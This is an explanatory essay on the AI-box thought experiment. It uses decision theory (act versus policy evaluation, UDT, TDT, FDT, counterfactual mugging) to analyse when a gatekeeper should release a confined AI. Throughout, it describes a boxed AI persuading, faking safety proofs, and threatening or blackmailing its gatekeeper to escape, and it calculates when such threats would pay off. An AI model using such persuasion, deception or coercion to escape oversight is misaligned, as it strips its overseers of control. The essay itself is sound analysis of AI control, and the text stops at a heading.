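# The AI-box gatekeeper's decision: judged as a policy set in advance or as a single act at the moment of release

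## The AI-box setup and the question it raises

An AI box confines an artificial intelligence to sealed hardware, where it can affect the outside world only by exchanging text with a gatekeeper, the one person who can let it out. The idea comes from debates about how people could deal safely with an AI far more intelligent than they are. The obvious worry is that such an AI would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Nobody could count on confining it again, so the gatekeeper has to treat release as irreversible.

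We can judge the gatekeeper's decision by whether, given everything the gatekeeper knows at the moment of release, opening the box has better expected results than keeping it shut. We can also judge it by whether the best plan was to follow the rule the gatekeeper settled on before the conversation began, whatever the AI turned out to say. In ordinary life the two standards usually give the same answer, but philosophers who study rational choice have found cases where they don't, and some of those cases look a lot like a conversation with a very capable AI.

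### The dispute and the rules

The usual form of the setup comes from *AI-Box Experiments*, a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sent to a mailing list on 6 July 2002. It opens with two people arguing. One proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other replies that this might work for a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would persuade them to let it out. The first speaker answers, "There is no chance I could be persuaded to let the AI out." The second then offers to play the AI in a private chat for at least two hours, and to pay $10 if the attempt to get out fails.

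The first speaker begins with a conditional rule, to hold the AI until its makers are convinced, but later makes a boast that amounts to an unconditional one. The conditional rule requires the gatekeeper to let conversation affect the decision, which gives the AI a way to influence it, while the unconditional rule would keep even a safe AI confined forever. Yudkowsky was mainly challenging the conditional rule. Replying to a sceptic the next day in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) described people who planned to build an AI and not let it out "until it convinces us that it's Friendly", and said the point was to show them that they were wrong about their own resistance to persuasion.

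Two games had already taken place by then, with no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. On a web page of the same year, Yudkowsky set out a protocol based on that experience. One person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, and they communicate only by typing. The gatekeeper alone has the physical ability and the social right to release the AI. (A real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but that is a different problem.) The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed minimum and can't spend the time listening to music instead. The AI player can lose before the time is up only by conceding, and may continue afterwards for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. In a second message to the list, headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) reported that one of the early games lasted about four hours.

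The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question does not count, nor does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or grant a limited internet connection, even though a real AI could use either to escape. The AI player may lie and use any persuasive trick, but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The only real money at stake is the "handicap", which the AI player pays if the gatekeeper holds out. The gatekeeper may resist with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and has the final say in disputes over the rules.

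Afterwards both players keep the conversation secret and report only the outcome. Yudkowsky won some of these games and lost others, as his *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) recounts. The protocol describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

### What the gatekeeper may plan in advance

The gatekeeper may make any resolution, "as strongly as you like, as far in advance as you like". The rules allow a player to swear before the game to answer "no" to everything.

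The gatekeeper may not, however, back the oath with outside safeguards. The gatekeeper can't arrange for the AI's hardware to be destroyed if the AI argues for its freedom, at least not until the minimum time has run out. The AI also doesn't need to win the consent of a committee. The gatekeeper can't consult real friends, but may ask the AI to rebut advice from imaginary ones.

Setting conditions for release doesn't help the gatekeeper much either. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and within the game the cure is real. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say the week has passed. The AI player also dictates the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, including an inspection of the AI's source code, because a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code and disguise its thoughts. A plan such as "release only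 if it passes this check" therefore gives the gatekeeper very little protection in the game. The gatekeeper is protected by being free to disregard the result.

The rules here draw a distinction that decision theorists also draw, between intending to follow a policy and being committed to it. A policy is a rule that fixes in advance how the gatekeeper responds to each thing the AI might say or show. The simplest example is "never release". A commitment is an arrangement that makes departing from the policy impossible or penalizes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the standard examples. A saver who joins a retirement scheme with a penalty for early withdrawal makes it more expensive to spend the money early. Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, had his crew tie him to the mast and resist his attempts to get free. Someone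 who merely intends to save, or to sail past, has the same options and payoffs as before and must stick to the plan anyway.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes the same two kinds of "binding". An agent may have an extra act available that leads straight to where the plan would have ended, or may just have extra willpower. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, holds that the extra act turns the later self into an automaton who carries out the plan and no longer decides anything. If the gatekeeper were in that condition, the AI would have nobody to argue with. It makes sense for the game to exclude such devices, because Yudkowsky wrote it to test people who thought that having made up their minds was enough.

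The exclusion isn't quite complete. The handicap is a weak commitment, since release costs the gatekeeper $10 or $20, and a gatekeeper who gives in is supposed to say so in public. Hal Finney, another member of the list, thought the early players might not have been seriously committed. They said they were, but what did they think would happen if they changed their minds? Finney proposed that third parties question the gatekeeper in public beforehand and supply reasons for keeping the AI in, so that any later change of mind would impress onlookers more. This would probably also make a change of mind more embarrassing, and so make the gatekeeper's intention slightly more like a commitment.

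The gatekeeper, then, mostly has a resolution, which Richard Holton defines in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* as a special kind of intention that people form partly to overcome inclinations they expect to pull the other way. Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, likewise separates resolutions from intentions that a person may revise on a whim. For Holton, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably give up a resolution because the expected temptation arrived. They don't if they give it up after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise, unless that conviction is itself a rationalization produced by the temptation. If the gatekeeper's premise was "this AI is dangerous", the AI will spend two hours attacking that premise, and a refutation and a rationalization may feel the same to the gatekeeper during the conversation.

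### Judging the act and judging the policy

Suppose a gatekeeper has resolved never to release the AI. Ninety minutes into their conversation, the AI argues that it is safe, and she can't find a flaw in the argument. Should she release it?

Act evaluation judges her decision by the expected results of that one choice, given everything she knows when she makes it. "Expected" has a technical meaning. Give each possible outcome a number for how good it is, its utility, multiply each number by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and add up:

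EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

Suppose that releasing a safe AI is worth 100, releasing a dangerous one is worth −1,000, and keeping the box shut is worth 0. If the argument leaves the gatekeeper 95% confident that the AI is safe, release has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, so it is better than keeping the box shut. With these numbers, she should release the AI at any confidence above about 91%. Her resolution to keep the box shut affects the calculation only if breaking it would itself make her worse off. But her 95% confidence has to take into account everything she knows, including that a dangerous AI, if it were clever enough, would also present an argument she couldn't fault.

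Policy evaluation judges the same decision by the expected results of the whole policy it belongs to, seen from before the conversation. Without assuming anything about what the AI will say, the gatekeeper compares "never release" with rivals such as "release if I can't fault the argument". For each policy, she adds up the results over all the conversations she might have had, with safe AIs and dangerous ones, including anything the AI would do because she has that policy. If "never release" comes out ahead, she keeps the box shut however good the AI's argument is, because the policy already covered the case in which she hears a good one.

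### Predictors and Newcomb's problem

That clause about what the AI does because of her policy matters a great deal if the AI is a predictor, an agent that forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time filled the opaque box if she foresaw that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

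Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most pleased to learn one had performed. Taking only the opaque box is worth an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth an average of $11,000, from a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. So followers of EDT take only the opaque box.

Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) take both boxes because they choose the act whose causal effects have the best expected value. The predictor has left, and nothing anyone does now will change what is in the box. If the probability that it is full is q, then taking one box yields an expected $1,000,000 × q, and taking both yields $1,000 more, whatever q is. Each step of this reasoning is hard to fault, but people who follow it usually get only $1,000. Both theories use the formula above, but "if" means "given the evidence that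 she does this" in EDT and "as a causal result of her doing this" in CDT.

With these sums, EDT gives taking one box the higher expected value once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, far below 99%. An AI that guessed its gatekeeper's behaviour only slightly better than chance might therefore create a problem of this kind, if the stakes were lopsided enough.

Schwarz regards it as uncontroversial that anyone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction is made should do so. A causal decision theorist can agree, since an early commitment causes the predictor to put the money in. But the same theorist will advise a person who made no commitment to take both boxes once the prediction is over. Yudkowsky and Soares find this split unacceptable. They argue that if it is rational to commit in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. Updateless, timeless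 and functional decision theory all develop this thought in some form. Schwarz disagrees. A person with the power to bind herself might well end up taking one box, but she would be executing a plan, and in Schwarz's view nobody can rationally decide to take one box when the moment comes.

### Act, policy, and whoever set the policy

Part of this dispute is about what is being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take only one. On this view, a person who takes both has prepared badly and then chosen well. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) uses the term "evaluative focal point" for the thing being assessed, which could be an act, a character, a disposition or a set of rules. He objects that Yudkowsky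 and Soares switch between several of these when they claim that their theory gets the most utility.

It helps to judge separately the gatekeeper's act, the policy she acts under, and the person or institution that set the policy. Suppose a laboratory puts one employee alone at the terminal with no instructions beyond "use your judgment". The AI is dangerous, but it makes a superb argument for release. On the evidence she has, release is the best choice open to her, and she releases it. Her act was reasonable, the policy was terrible, and most of the blame belongs to the managers who wrote it and gave her no one to consult. Or suppose the managers had good grounds for a strict rule against release, but the AI happened to be safe, and the gatekeeper's refusal deprived the world of a cure that only a free AI could have delivered. One person may say she was right to refuse and another that the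 refusal was a disaster, and they needn't be contradicting each other. These distinctions are easy to miss in Yudkowsky's game because the same player sets the policy and has to carry it out.

Even someone who cares only about the results of each release might want gatekeepers to follow a fixed rule. MacAskill makes the general point with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and does better with rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early. If gatekeepers who weigh every argument on its merits release more dangerous AIs than gatekeepers who follow a rule, then someone who judges only individual acts has a reason to recommend the rule.

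## How the two methods calculate, and when they agree

### The threshold for release

An example with made-up numbers shows how each method works. As before, releasing a safe AI is worth 100, releasing an unsafe one is worth −1,000, and keeping the box shut is worth 0. This time, the gatekeeper also thinks before the conversation that there is a 10% chance the AI is safe. The expected value of releasing it without talking to it would be 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −890, so she begins with the box shut.

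Under act evaluation, she opens the box if release has a better expected result than 0, given everything she has learned so far. Write p for the probability she now gives to the AI being safe. Then

EU(release) = p × 100 − (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,100p − 1,000

This is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,100, the earlier figure of about 91%. The threshold depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. If the loss from releasing an unsafe AI were 10,000, she would have to be about 99% sure.

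The evidence needed to take her from 10% to 91% is easier to calculate in odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9 in favour of safety, and the threshold is odds of 10 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, she multiplies her starting odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the AI is safe than if it is unsafe. Going from one-ninth to ten means multiplying by 90, so she should release the AI only after it does something that a safe AI would be more than 90 times as likely to do as an unsafe one. The gatekeeper who was 95% confident after ninety minutes would have needed a ratio of 171 if she too had started at 10%.

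A good argument can fall far short of this. If an unsafe AI would be just as likely as a safe one to make the argument, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the gatekeeper's probability that the AI is safe should stay at 10%, however impressed she is. If a safe AI would be twice as likely to make it, her probability should rise to about 18%.

Now suppose the AI will send one of two messages, either a persuasive argument for release or what looks like a mathematical proof that it is safe. A safe AI finds a proof in half of all conversations and falls back on the argument in the other half. An unsafe AI manages to fake a proof in one conversation out of 200 and uses the argument the rest of the time. (Whether any real test would be so hard to fake is another matter.)

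A proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.005 = 100. It raises the probability of safety to 91.7%, just over the threshold, so release has an expected utility of about +9. The argument lowers the probability to 5.3%, because unsafe AIs use it more often than safe ones, so release has an expected utility of about −942. Under act evaluation, she therefore releases the AI if it gives a proof but not if it gives the argument.

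### Calculating a whole policy

A follower of updateless decision theory (UDT) lists every possible policy, meaning every mapping from what she might observe to what she might do. She calculates each policy's expected utility using her prior, the probabilities she held before she observed anything, and follows the best one. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, followers of CDT and EDT instead pick the best act using their posterior beliefs, the ones they hold after taking in the evidence.

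With two possible messages and two possible replies to each, the gatekeeper has four policies to compare. The middle columns show how much each policy gains or loses from safe and unsafe AIs, weighted by the prior probability of each type.

| Policy | From safe AIs | From unsafe AIs | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release for a proof only | +5 | −4.5 | +0.5 |
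| Release for the argument only | +5 | −895.5 | −890.5 |
| Always release | +10 | −900 | −890 |

The +5 in the second row, for example, is the 0.1 chance that the AI is safe, times the 0.5 chance that a safe AI finds a proof, times 100. The −4.5 is 0.9 × 0.005 × −1,000. The best policy is to release for a proof only, which is also what she would do under act evaluation.

The two methods also have the same break-even point, which is an unsafe AI faking a proof in one conversation out of 180. If it could do so in one out of 100, the second policy would be worth 5 − 9 = −4, and "never release" would be best. Act evaluation would also favor refusing release, because the proof's likelihood ratio would have dropped to 50.

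Nobody could carry out the full policy calculation for a real conversation. Ten possible messages allow 1,024 policies, and an AI typing freely for two hours could say far more than ten things. UDT is therefore better read as a standard for judging policies than as instructions for the gatekeeper to follow during the conversation.

### Dai's two versions

The theory originally chose between individual outputs rather than whole policies. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described a decision from the point of view of a computer program that receives all its memories and perceptions as input and has to return an output. Dai treated the world as a larger program that calls the smaller one, perhaps in several places. The smaller program calculates how the larger one would run given each possible output, and returns the output with the best expected result.

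McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restated this as a formula. For an input X and a possible output Y,

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The sum runs over every possible history E of the world. U(E) is how good that history is, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that it would happen if the program returned Y on receiving X. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and did not specify how it would work.

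The formula never removes the histories that conflict with X. An ordinary reasoner who learns that a coin has landed heads sets the probability of tails to zero, but Dai's program keeps the tails histories in the sum. Usually they make no difference, because they turn out the same whatever the program outputs when given "heads", and so they add the same amount to every option. If something in a tails history does depend on that output, it counts in the comparison between options.

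In February 2010 Dai reported a case that this version gets wrong. Someone has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and if they choose alike, they get nothing. You are copy 1. To work out what would happen if your procedure returned A on seeing "1", you need to know what it would return on seeing "2". If the other copy would do the same as you, you both get nothing whatever you pick. If it would do the opposite, A and B are equally good, so you may as well pick A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also picks A, so you both get nothing.

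The revised version, UDT1.1, compares complete mappings before it looks at the input:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

f is a rule that assigns an output to every input. In the copying case there are four such rules, and two of them, "A on 1 and B on 2" and the reverse, earn each copy $10. If both copies break the tie the same way, they choose the same rule, and each applies it to its own number, so their outputs differ.

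*Updateless Decision Theory* describes a form of the problem without physical copies. Someone tosses a coin, shows the result to an agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent using the 2009 version of the theory may choose $10, depending on its prior, while one using the revised version always chooses $20.

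This revision changes nothing in the two-message example, because the gatekeeper's reply to a proof is good or bad regardless of how she would reply to an argument. The revision matters when replies produce a good result only in combination. The table above uses the revised version.

### Why the answers match

The two methods had to agree in this example. The expected utility of any policy there is a sum with one term for each message:

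EU(policy) = Σ P(message) × EU(the policy's reply, given that message)

The gatekeeper's reply to a proof appears only in the term for proofs, and her reply to the argument appears only in the other term. She can therefore maximize the total by choosing the best reply to each message separately, given that she has received it, as she would under act evaluation. A proof arrives with probability 0.0545, and release is then worth about 9.17. Multiplying the two gives the +0.5 in the table.

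A person can solve a problem with several stages by specifying every action in advance or by deciding at each stage when she gets there. If she maximizes expected utility, the two solutions are equivalent. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, credit this old result in statistics to Raiffa and Schlaifer.

A second paper, *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2012), illustrates the idea with a choice of desserts. Someone plans to turn down scones and then choose ice cream over cake. Her choices are "subtree perfect" if she would also choose ice cream had she only ever been offered ice cream and cake. The paper's main result is a simple test of whether a decision rule guarantees this for every problem, and hardly any rule except maximizing expected utility passes it. This is a problem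 for a gatekeeper who thinks a single probability like 10% is spurious and prefers a range like 1% to 30%. Many rules for choosing with such ranges don't guarantee that her plan will match her later choices, even if the AI makes no predictions.

Even under expected utility, the two methods do not always agree. In one of Huntley and Troffaes' examples, a person will face a choice between a gamble worth 1.2 and a sure reward of 1, but only if a particular event occurs. If the event has a probability of one half, planning ahead and choosing on the spot both favour the gamble. If its probability is zero, the planner has no reason to prefer either plan, because she expects never to face the choice. Yet if the choice did come up, she would want the gamble.

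If a gatekeeper assigns a message zero probability, her policy calculation doesn't determine how she should reply to it. The AI may be much more inventive than she is, so it could well say something she had never imagined. She would then have to fall back on act evaluation or on a blanket rule such as "refuse anything unexpected".

Despite the name "updateless", a follower of UDT still responds to evidence, because the best policy assigns different outputs to different histories. Dai illustrated this with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. A program has to give the probability that each ball will be red as someone draws them out, and it scores points for accuracy. The best mapping from past draws to predictions starts at 1/2, then gives 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. Ordinary updating gives the same figures.

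For a gatekeeper to rely on the two methods agreeing, P(message) in the formula above must not depend on her policy. The AI must send the same messages with the same probabilities whatever her policy is. Huntley and Troffaes assume that a person's decision has no bearing on which events occur, and their paper does not cover cases where it does.

The agreement also depends on the gatekeeper. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, says one might expect a plan to be rational to adopt exactly when it is rational to carry out if the person revises her beliefs by conditionalisation, and knows both that she does this and that she will choose rationally at each point. Conditionalisation means that after learning something, she adopts the probabilities she previously held on the supposition that it was true. A gatekeeper whose reasoning stays sound throughout the conversation meets these conditions.

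Finally, there must be only one copy of the gatekeeper, because the sum assumes that each reply comes from one person who knows who she is, and that it decides what happens to only one box.

### Adding a predictor

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in which the first of these conditions fails. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes Omega, an honest being that predicts people very reliably. In Dai's version, which swaps Nesov's heads and tails, Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. You first learn all this after the coin has landed heads, when Omega asks for the money. You will never meet Omega again.

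Under act evaluation, you refuse, because the coin has already landed and paying would only lose you $100. Under policy evaluation, you compare "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked" as policies chosen before the toss. With a perfect predictor, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of zero, so a follower of UDT pays.

Without the prediction, the two methods would agree. If Omega gave $10,000 to everyone after tails, a policy of paying after heads would lose $50 on average, and you would keep your money under both methods. With the prediction, your reply to "heads" also affects what happens after tails. Your reply therefore appears in both terms of the sum, and you can't maximize them one at a time. The prediction needn't be very accurate. If Omega is right with probability a, paying is the better policy whenever 5,000 × (2a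 − 1) is more than 50, which means any accuracy above 50.5%.

Followers of CDT and EDT would both have agreed to pay if asked early enough, but they differ on how early that is. *Updateless Decision Theory* supposes that Omega makes its prediction by scanning the person. Before the scan, a follower of CDT will commit to paying, just as she would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Between the scan and the coin toss, she refuses, because she can no longer affect the prediction. A follower of EDT will still commit then, provided she sees her choice as evidence of what Omega predicted, and she changes her mind only when she learns how the coin landed. So a gatekeeper who follows CDT has a reason to commit before the AI has formed its picture of her, but not after.

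Nesov noted that a person could prepare for such an encounter by signing a contract that would make them lose $1,000 if they refused to pay. But nobody would sign such a contract without having heard of the game. He ended by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning, and readers disagreed. Some thought that anyone who would want to be the sort of person who pays should pay when the time comes. Others replied that the coin had already landed, so paying could no longer gain them anything.

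Another reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. A follower of UDT has to use her prior to decide which of these beings to prepare for. Suppose she will meet exactly one of them, and the probability that it is No-mega is n. Being someone who would pay Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − n), and being someone who would refuse is worth $10,000 × n, so she should be a payer only if n is below about one third. This reply keeps the theory consistent, but it makes the decision depend on beliefs that may be hard to justify. A gatekeeper who chooses a policy this way needs an opinion about what kinds of AI she might face and how each kind would respond to her policy.

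The same thing can happen in the two-message example. Suppose an unsafe AI can foresee whether a proof would get it out. It makes little effort against a gatekeeper who never opens the box, and produces a fake proof in one conversation out of 200, as before. It works much harder against a gatekeeper who opens the box for a proof, and produces a fake in one conversation out of 20. The policy "release for a proof only" is now worth 5 − 45 = −40, so "never release" is better.

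A follower of CDT who receives a proof from this AI will find that the reply she doesn't expect to give looks better. If she believes the AI expected her to refuse, she can infer that it wasn't trying to fake proofs, so this one is strong evidence and release is worth about +9. But if this reasoning convinces her to release, the AI probably foresaw that. Fakes are then ten times as common, the probability of safety is only about 53%, and release is worth about −421. A follower of EDT refuses because she regards her own willingness to release as a sign that the AI was trying to fake a proof. A follower of UDT had already decided to refuse before the message arrived.

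### Timeless and functional decision theory

UDT was partly Dai's attempt to reconstruct a theory that Yudkowsky had mentioned but not yet published. Yudkowsky outlined that theory, timeless decision theory (TDT), a few days later in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). Under TDT, people should choose as though they controlled the result of the abstract computation that their reasoning carries out, wherever that computation takes place.

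Yudkowsky explained this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both working out 123 × 456. If you see 56,088 on the Martian display, you know what the other one shows. Neither calculator affects the other, but both displays depend on the same fact of arithmetic. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who works out your choice by running your reasoning is like the second calculator. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) objects that imagining a different choice with the same prediction means imagining one computation with two different results. A follower of TDT imagines the choice and the prediction changing together, and so takes only the opaque box.

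Unlike a follower of UDT, a follower of TDT updates on what she has seen before considering what her computation should return. When Omega asks for $100, she already knows that the coin landed heads. Omega's prediction depends on the same computation as her choice, but it would have earned her money only after tails, which she has ruled out. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists TDT's answer as undefined, and adds that Yudkowsky has argued for paying if Omega is going to repeat the game. In his 2009 outline, Yudkowsky allows that Nesov and Dai may have solved a problem that TDT leaves open.

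Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, deals with observations in much the same way as UDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison, a follower of CDT who learns something new drops the possibilities that conflict with it, while a follower of FDT keeps them. She treats what she has learned as an input to her decision procedure and asks what would happen if the procedure gave this or that output *on this input*.

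They illustrate the consequences with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if she foresees that the person, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose you see both boxes full. Followers of CDT and EDT take both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT compares two ways her procedure could respond to the sight of a full box:

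- If it takes one box, then 99% of the time the predictor foresees this and the person gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. The average is $990,010.
- If it takes both, then 1% of the time the predictor makes a mistake and the person gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% she finds the second box empty and takes the $1,000. The average is $11,000.

So she leaves the $1,000 behind, although she can see the million in front of her. As Schwarz explains the theory, her choice depends on what the box would contain under different assumptions about what FDT recommends, not on what she can see in it.

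It is less clear how to work out such things in general. A procedure that returns one answer could not have returned another, just as 123 × 456 could not have been 56,089, so someone following FDT has to reason about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think that finding a way to identify these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) offers a way around this problem for agents that are part of the world they are predicting. Such an agent treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do, which preserves some of the ideas behind FDT without having to suppose anything impossible.

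Correlation by itself does not make FDT differ from CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that followers of FDT smoke, as followers of CDT do, because the lesion doesn't predict their choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which defends CDT, argues that smoking is still right even if the lesion affects people's decision rule as well as their desires, and that FDT should recommend it too. It challenges anyone who then takes one box in Newcomb's problem to explain how the two cases differ. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the predictor contains a model of the person's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. On that view, a gatekeeper's policy gives FDT a reason to depart from CDT only if the AI is actually reasoning about her. A correlation between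 stubborn gatekeepers and more dangerous AIs isn't enough.

### A threat the gatekeeper has already heard

Suppose the gatekeeper has just read a message threatening terrible harm unless she releases the AI. Followers of CDT and EDT take the threat as given and ask which reply is best. A follower of TDT also takes the threat as given, but she considers other places where her reasoning is running as well. All three may give in if the threat is believable and bad enough.

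A follower of UDT or FDT asks which policy for replying to threats has the best results overall, including its effect on whether the AI makes threats at all. Once she reads a threat, she knows which part of her policy applies, but she still counts the conversations in which the AI made no threat because it foresaw her refusal. If those conversations matter enough, she refuses, even when giving in would be better now that she has been threatened.

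The same reasoning can favour carrying out threats. In an example from *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. He steals something small, and revenge would now do her more harm than good. Under standard game theory, she should let it go, because the theory excludes any plan that a player would not want to carry out when the moment came. This requirement is called subgame perfection, and Huntley and Troffaes modelled their subtree perfectness on it. UDT does not require subgame perfection. If Bob seldom steals from people who take revenge, Alice will rarely have to carry out her threat, and being vengeful may be her best policy. An AI could use this kind of reasoning as well as the gatekeeper.

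### Prediction, copies and a change in the judge

Three things can make the two methods disagree: an AI that predicts the gatekeeper, copies of the gatekeeper, and a change in the gatekeeper's own judgment.

Prediction makes the AI's behaviour depend on her policy, as it does with threats and faked proofs.

With copies, one piece of reasoning determines what several individuals do, and the gatekeeper may have to decide under self-locating uncertainty, without knowing which of them she is. This can sometimes bring the two methods closer together. In counterfactual mugging, Omega might make its prediction by simulating you, and the simulated person would also believe that the coin had landed heads. If you may be that person, handing over the $100 could cause Omega to pay the $10,000. If you care about the original getting the money, paying is the better act once you think there is more than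 about a 1% chance that you are the simulation. *Updateless Decision Theory* accepts that followers of CDT and EDT can reach UDT's answer this way.

A change in the gatekeeper's judgment can make the two methods disagree even if the AI makes no predictions and copies no one. In the original two-message example, suppose the AI sends the argument. Given her original probabilities, the gatekeeper should now think the AI is 5.3% likely to be safe, but ninety minutes of skilled conversation have left her 95% sure that it is. She therefore calculates the expected utility of release as +45, whereas her original probabilities give −942. Under the policy she set in advance, she still keeps the box shut. The policy protects her only if she follows it as first calculated, because if she recalculates the best policy with her new beliefs, she will again conclude that she should open the box.

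## Threats against a gatekeeper who can be predicted

An AI that threatens its gatekeeper wants her to open the box, and hurting her after she refuses won't open it. An AI that can foresee her refusal therefore has no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky relied on this in 2010, when LessWrong readers were discussing a boxed AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its gatekeeper. His answer was to press the reset button every time, so that he would never face such a threat. Any AI that knew him well enough to simulate the conversation would also know the threat was pointless. The policy was meant to prevent the threat from being made, not to save the copies, since the AI might already have hurt them.

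### When a threat is worth making

Suppose the AI values its release at 100, and values the rest of the conversation, including any other chances of release it brings, at 10. (These are the AI's own utilities and aren't comparable with the gatekeeper's.) Let y be the probability that the gatekeeper gives in to a threat. If she resets the AI whenever she refuses, a threat is worth 100y to the AI and keeping quiet is worth 10, so it threatens her only if y is above 10%. If she refuses but lets the conversation go on, the AI loses nothing when a threat fails, so it may as well try one however small y is. Refusing therefore deters threats only if she also resets the AI. Yudkowsky's game rules out a reset button at first, but a real laboratory could install one.

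Giving in occasionally can be worse than giving in every time. Suppose the AI knows y exactly and will cause a loss of 2,000 if the gatekeeper refuses. Releasing it gives her an expected loss of 890, as in the earlier example. If she never gives in, she hears no threats and loses nothing. If she always gives in, she loses 890. If she gives in 15% of the time, the AI still finds it worth threatening her, and she loses an average of 0.15 × 890 + 0.85 × 2,000 = 1,833.5.

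### How accurate the AI has to be

Suppose the gatekeeper has a fixed rule and the AI has to guess the rule. The AI threatens her only if it expects her to give in, and its guess is right with probability q, whichever rule she has.

Under act evaluation, a gatekeeper who has just read the threat compares a loss of 890 with a loss of 2,000, and opens the box. Under policy evaluation, she compares two rules before the conversation begins:

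- If her rule is to give in, the AI foresees this with probability q and threatens her. She loses 890q on average.
- If her rule is to refuse, the AI misjudges her with probability 1 − q, threatens her and carries the threat out. She loses 2,000(1 − q) on average.

Refusing is the better rule when 2,000(1 − q) is less than 890q, or when q is above 2,000/2,890 (about 0.69). If the AI is right 90% of the time, she expects to lose 200 by refusing and 801 by giving in.

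For a threat of any size T, the AI's accuracy has to be above T/(T + 890) for refusal to be the better rule.

| Harm threatened | Act evaluation | Policy evaluation refuses if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Refuse | 36% |
| 890 | Either | 50% |
| 2,000 | Give in | 69% |
| 10,000 | Give in | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | Give in | 99.9% |

If the AI predicts the gatekeeper correctly only half the time, it is guessing, so her rule has no effect on whether it threatens her, and the two methods agree about every threat. If it predicts better than that, she should still refuse any threat smaller than 890 under both methods, so they can disagree only about threats of something worse than releasing the AI. There may not be many of those, because a dangerous AI could do whatever it had threatened and more once released. The methods also agree that she should give in to enormous threats, unless the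 AI is an extraordinarily good predictor, so policy evaluation doesn't support refusing every threat on principle.

These figures probably make giving in look better than it is. The loss of 890 assumes that the gatekeeper still thinks there is a 10% chance the AI is safe, which is high for an AI that has just threatened her. If only unsafe AIs make threats, the loss from release is 1,000, and the accuracy required for a threat of 2,000 falls to two-thirds. The figures also assume that the AI will carry out its threat. It gains nothing by doing so after she has refused, and it has few ways to hurt anyone while it stays in the box. With the original figures, act evaluation favours giving in only if she thinks the AI is more than 44.5% likely to carry out its threat.

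### Blackmail letters

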